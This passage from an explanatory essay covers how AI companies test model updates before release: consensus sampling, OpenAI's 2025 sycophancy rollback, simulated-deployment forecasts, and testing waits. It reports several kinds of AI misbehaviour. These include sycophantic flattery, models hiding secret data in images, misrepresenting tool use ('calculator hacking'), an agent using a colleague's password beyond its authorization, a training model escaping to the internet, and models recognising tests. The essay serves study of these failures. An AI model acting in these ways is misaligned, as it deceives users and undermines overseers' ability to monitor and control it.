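When the system abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted, so the trusted region stays as the operator set it, even if every request just outside it would have gone well. A mentor's answer helps the user and shows the system what to do next time. Liaw and Plaut cite several algorithms that query a mentor a limited number of times and have proven regret guarantees even when mistakes are irreversible.

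Mentors also solve the problem of every request being unfamiliar. If a pharmacist answers the first few, the system gets some evidence without putting a user at risk. But the pharmacist has to know the right answer and be available in time. Liaw and Plaut studied abstention instead because they think human supervision may be impractical for every deployed system, and because a system may have to behave safely until help arrives.

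A medicines service could combine the two by sending unfamiliar questions to a pharmacist during the day and, at night, telling users who ask them to call an emergency line. The service would still need to recognise unfamiliar questions at night, and if it missed one, the existing model's answer would go straight to the user.

### Consensus sampling

Sometimes the company has several models and no reason to trust any particular one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine the models so that the result is nearly as safe as the safest of them. The company assumes that at least s of its k models are safe on a given request, but doesn't have to know which. It also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

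1. It picks one of the k models at random and has it draft a reply.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models would give this reply.
3. It sends the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If it hasn't sent a reply after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three models receive the overdose question from the previous section, and the company sets s to 2. Recommending a dose is the dangerous reply.

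| | Refer to a pharmacist | Explain the risks | Recommend a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Model C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average of all three | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.01 |
| Chance of sending a draft | 69% | 66% | 4% |

Model C often drafts a dangerous reply, but the other two models would hardly ever give it, so the algorithm nearly always rejects it. With five rounds, the algorithm recommends a dose in 1.9% of cases and abstains in 3%. A model chosen at random would recommend a dose 27% of the time.

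Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, the bound is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The proof starts with one round, in which the algorithm sends any given reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. That can't be more than the average over the s safest models, whichever they are. Adding this up over all unsafe replies shows that the probability of sending one in a single round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the probability is at most R times that.

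This method doesn't require anyone to define what counts as unsafe, because the bound holds for every possible set of bad replies. It can therefore cover harms that no reviewer could find by reading the reply. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image in a way that is provably undetectable from the image alone, but that model gives the image a much higher probability than the other models do.

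A company with only a baseline and a candidate can set k to 2 and s to 1. The bound is then relative to the safer of the two, and the company doesn't have to know which one that is. With the probabilities from the previous section (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the baseline, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the candidate), two rounds give a 16% risk of recommending a dose, below the bound of 20%, and a 36% chance of abstaining. Conformal policy control could meet a chosen risk limit here only if the company already knew that the baseline met it.

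### When the models don't agree

If the algorithm sends a reply in any one round with probability Z, it abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. When most of the models are safe, Z is at least Δ/s, where s is the number of safe models and Δ is their overlap, the sum over all replies of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each reply. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R.

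Reducing the chance of abstaining below 1% takes 44 rounds. The proven bound on risk is then 44 times the average risk of the safe models, but the actual factor is never more than 1/Z, which is at most 10 here. Kalai and colleagues show that no method using the same information can improve on this trade-off between risk and abstention.

Long replies are a problem here, as they are in conformal policy control. Two good models may give the same advice in different words, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the reply. The algorithm then nearly always abstains. It is better suited to short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

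*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. It records acceptance probabilities from failed rounds and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for the task. This would be convenient for users, but it can't avoid the trade-off unless it identifies unsafe models reliably. If the safe models never agree on a reply and the system has to send one anyway, the safety of that reply depends on a single model.

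Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm on 30 image prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to hide a 20-digit card number in each picture. A decoder could recover the number from all 150 images with a hidden number.

| Method | Abstained | Sent an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
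| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

A result of 0% on 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The researchers call the experiment a sanity check. It was an easy test because the two honest sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly, while the dishonest source gave a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to everything else. Independently developed models would agree far less often.

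The guarantee also applies to each request separately. Kalai and colleagues prove that one output can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret on average. With R = 4 this is about 2.3 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking the whole 67-bit card number over 29 images.

### When the models share a fault

The bound is useful only if s models are safe on the same request. Suppose model B in the overdose example has the same fault as model C, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the company still sets s to 2. The safest two models now have an average risk of 0.405, so the bound permits almost anything. Because the two faulty models agree, 67% of the replies the algorithm sends recommend a dose, compared with 54% if the company used no safeguard and chose a model at random.

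Setting s to 1 would fix this example. With five rounds, the algorithm would recommend a dose about 3% of the time but abstain 31% of the time. A single hostile model could also force it to abstain on every request by never giving a reply that the others would give.

The likelihood of a shared fault depends on its cause. An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s models, which is difficult if different companies trained them. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because some of these work on many models. They also say that the assumption that s models are safe is "neither trivial nor inherently justified".

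Two successive versions of one company's assistant are a poor choice for consensus sampling. If the company trained both on the same pharmacists' ratings, and the pharmacists overlooked an interaction between two medicines, both versions may be highly likely to recommend the combination. The algorithm would then be more likely to return that advice than a harmless reply on which the models disagree.

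## How OpenAI compared ChatGPT updates with the model in use

OpenAI compares each ChatGPT update with the version in use. In April 2025 the comparison favoured an update to GPT-4o, the model then in use, that the company had to withdraw. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its replies were geared to pleasing users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

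### The checks before release

To build such an update, developers test many small changes separately and combine them into one candidate. At the time, OpenAI put each candidate through these checks:

- Offline evaluations measured its performance on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and chat.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the candidate to see whether anything seemed wrong.
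- Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health.
- For the most capable models and for risky new products, testers also tried to provoke failures (red teaming).
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the candidate. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they used the service.

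OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, so a bad result didn't directly block a launch.

### Why the comparison favoured the wrong model

The April candidate combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

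The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the candidate. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its checks before release measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh the favourable evaluation and A/B test results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to release the candidate based on the results.

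The A/B test worked as designed, but it measured users' approval, which a model can gain through flattery. Suppose a candidate for the medicines assistant agrees with users who want to stop taking their tablets. It gets a thumbs-up from 85% of users, compared with 80% for the baseline, but the share of dangerous answers rises from 1% to 5%. A test with 10,000 users in each group would show the five-point gain in approval with a margin of error of about one point. Because the test doesn't measure dangerous answers, a larger one would only make the company more confident in wrongly choosing the candidate.

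The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it used some of the same information as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a test that counts them, even when those ratings no longer reflect good advice. The expert testers' impressions didn't have this problem. OpenAI's account doesn't give the A/B test's size or results, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

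### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, completed it on Friday and monitored the results over the next two days. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage, user feedback and internal signals. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. They began the full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

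OpenAI could return to the old version, which was still available and which it considered acceptable. But the new version went from a small test to all users in about a day. On Uber's example schedule, starting on the same Thursday, only 5% of users would have had the new version on Friday, and half on Sunday. Fewer people would have received bad advice, although with fewer complaints OpenAI might have discovered the problem later. On either schedule, OpenAI could not have undone what users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI says it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

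OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgement. A candidate can now fail even if it beats the current model in the A/B test.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In some cases it would add an early "alpha" phase for volunteers to give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but they may not resemble the people who turn to the model in a crisis. The sycophancy test covers a fault that OpenAI already knows about, so catching the next unexpected fault will again depend on somebody noticing it.

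### Replaying conversations with the next model

In June 2026, OpenAI published results from simulated deployment, a test in which a candidate model writes the next reply in real conversations that an earlier model began. The test could reveal unexpected faults before any user encounters them, but someone still has to judge the replies.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for known kinds, such as prohibited sexual content or lying to the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the real service. After release, the same graders examine real conversations, and the researchers compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

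The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. These came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

### How good the forecasts were

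OpenAI reports that the method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), counting only categories of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, which tests models on prompts that previously caused trouble, got 7 of the 13 right. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the new method runs from about 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases are independent. Adding misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tools, lowers the new method's score for large changes to 84%.

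Nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much, so the company can't tell which of its forecasts deserve the higher confidence.

A simpler forecast assumes that the candidate will misbehave exactly as often as the model it replaces. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues counted how often the simulation had the smaller error:

| Change in the real rate | Against the older prompt tests | Against assuming no change |
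|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 categories |
| Less than 1.5 times | 2 of 5 categories | 3 of 9 categories |
| All | 6 of 9 categories | 11 of 20 categories |

Over all 20 categories, the researchers found no evidence that the simulation was better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate. But a forecast of no change can never show that the candidate is worse, so the simulation is still more useful for deciding whether to release it.

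The median error over all the releases was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 bad replies in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

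Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was a different system for generating replies, which they have since corrected. They have not yet published results from the corrected system, so the improvement is expected but not confirmed.

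Evidence for the audit for new problems is also limited. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour. This was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers identified in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the test shows that the audit can find one fairly common fault.

OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but according to the paper, the researchers fixed the forecasts used in the main analysis after GPT-5.4's release, once they had updated their method. They had not yet looked at the real rates, so those rates could not have directly influenced the forecasts. However, the forecasts came too late for anyone to use them in the release decision.

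Even a perfect score would not prove that the graders detect harm. If they miss half of the dangerous replies both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast and the measured rate could both be 10 per 100,000 while the true rate is 20. Similarly, a grader that rates flattery as highly as users do could let through another sycophantic update while the forecast still looked accurate.

### Whether the model can tell

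The simulation is meant to prevent models from behaving well because they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional evaluations. A separate copy of the model did the labelling after reading each finished conversation, so these figures measure how much the conversations look like tests, not how often the model suspected a test while replying.

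Williams and colleagues looked for such suspicions in the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones. In a set of evaluations designed to detect scheming, it did so 27% of the time. The simulation is much closer to real use than those evaluations are on this measure, which assumes that the model writes down what influences it.

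In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. The published comparison doesn't cover a new candidate, which has to continue conversations that another model began and might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

### Conversations that the candidate would have steered elsewhere

A replay keeps the earlier turns fixed, including those the baseline wrote, so it can misrepresent how often a situation would arise with the candidate in use. Suppose 10,000 people ask the medicines assistant about a painkiller. The baseline answers cautiously, and 100 of them then ask how to exceed the maximum dose, but 1,000 would have asked this after the candidate's more agreeable answer. If the candidate answers that second question dangerously 20% of the time in both cases, replaying the second turns produces 20 dangerous answers, while real use would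 produce 200.

Sycophancy could easily build up in this way, since a user may express a stronger doubt after the model agrees with the first one. A replay can still reveal flattery in a single reply, but it can't show how the conversation would have gone after a series of flattering replies.

Williams and colleagues measured part of this effect by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own, then comparing the rates. The differences were usually smaller than the errors caused by the simulated environment. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts much. These results suggest the effect is modest when successive models behave alike, but the researchers warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities.

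Testing is also difficult when a model acts outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a program, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. The researchers therefore used a second model to imitate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. When the second model had the original code, examples of past tool responses and other information, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without this information, the rate was 11.6%. The simulated responses must be correct as well as realistic, even for actions that no earlier model has taken.

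OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

All 11 authors worked at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the main study without the company's private conversations. The researchers therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Independent researchers can use WildChat for a rough check on a company's claims.

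### A persistent model that didn't meet the bar

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on why. The model was better than its predecessors at avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task becomes difficult), but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and authorization of its task, or for how it reported its work to users.

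Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. For example, a coding agent that lacks permission to open a database can stop and ask, or it can find a colleague's password in a file and carry on. The second choice finishes more tasks, so it would score higher in an A/B test that counted them. If the agent did not report using the password, the user would have no reason to give it a bad rating. User feedback is therefore a less reliable check on a model's other behaviour when the model reports its actions poorly.

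The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise that bad behaviour could block a launch regardless of other results. Jain's statement compares the model with its predecessors only on laziness. It refers to a bar for scope and reporting, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been better or worse than the earlier models on either. A fixed bar works like the risk limit, but the statement gives no rates and doesn't define the bar. The reasons for the decision also come only from the company.

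### What OpenAI required by November 2026

Some of that year's failures happened before any release, too early for a comparison with the baseline during deployment to prevent the harm. An internal model in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September and got limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

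The policy itself, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, appeared in November 2026 and separates three stages:

1. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, which are closed environments with limited permissions. IT之家 adds that the training environments have no live internet connection and that a "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
2. During internal deployment, staff can give the model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors it for attempts to get round restrictions or send out confidential data.
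3. During external deployment, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

The evidence is supposed to come as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by data, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI was introducing a process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that the company accepted this would slow releases.

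OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it, and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

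Other researchers consider this access too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. An assessor who sees only evaluation results could miss faults like sycophancy, where the useful warning came from a few testers' impressions.

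Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. A capability limit would also be unlikely to catch a change like the GPT-4o update, which made the model more agreeable without necessarily making it more capable.

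### A minimum wait before internal use

The stages specify what a developer should check, but a company in a hurry can rush the checks. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed minimum testing period. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For the next 10 days, staff could use that version only for safety testing. Lawmakers might later extend the period to 90 days, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving memory, long tasks or many agents working together.

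The rule would apply to any model family that exceeded an absolute minimum of capability and was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could continue training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking training because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better training methods would accumulate during the delay and progress could jump once training resumed.

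During a wait, the company can't use its better model. If it finishes a new model every 60 days, a 90-day wait keeps its staff at least one model behind. Repairs could add to the delay. If testers find a fault on the ninth day and the developers retrain the model to fix it, the repaired version has different weights and therefore a new hash. Under a strict reading of the rule, the 10 days then start again.

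The wait could also prolong harm if the model already in use is unsafe, because it would delay a safer replacement too. The proposal therefore lets the auditor release one named version early to respond to a specific incident, such as damage that another model is already causing. This exception may not help with a slow harm that nobody has recognised as an incident.

The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to develop later models. This self-imposed commitment does not restrict other internal uses.

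Both periods are short by the standards of outside testing. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active testing.

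AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against postponing public release without also postponing development and internal use. If only public release is delayed, the company's staff can still give the model access to code and internal systems that ordinary users could never give it.

A waiting period helps only if somebody uses it to measure the right thing. If OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update for another 10 days, its existing evaluations would probably have looked just as good. For the delay to help, somebody would have had to use it to find out why the model felt slightly off.
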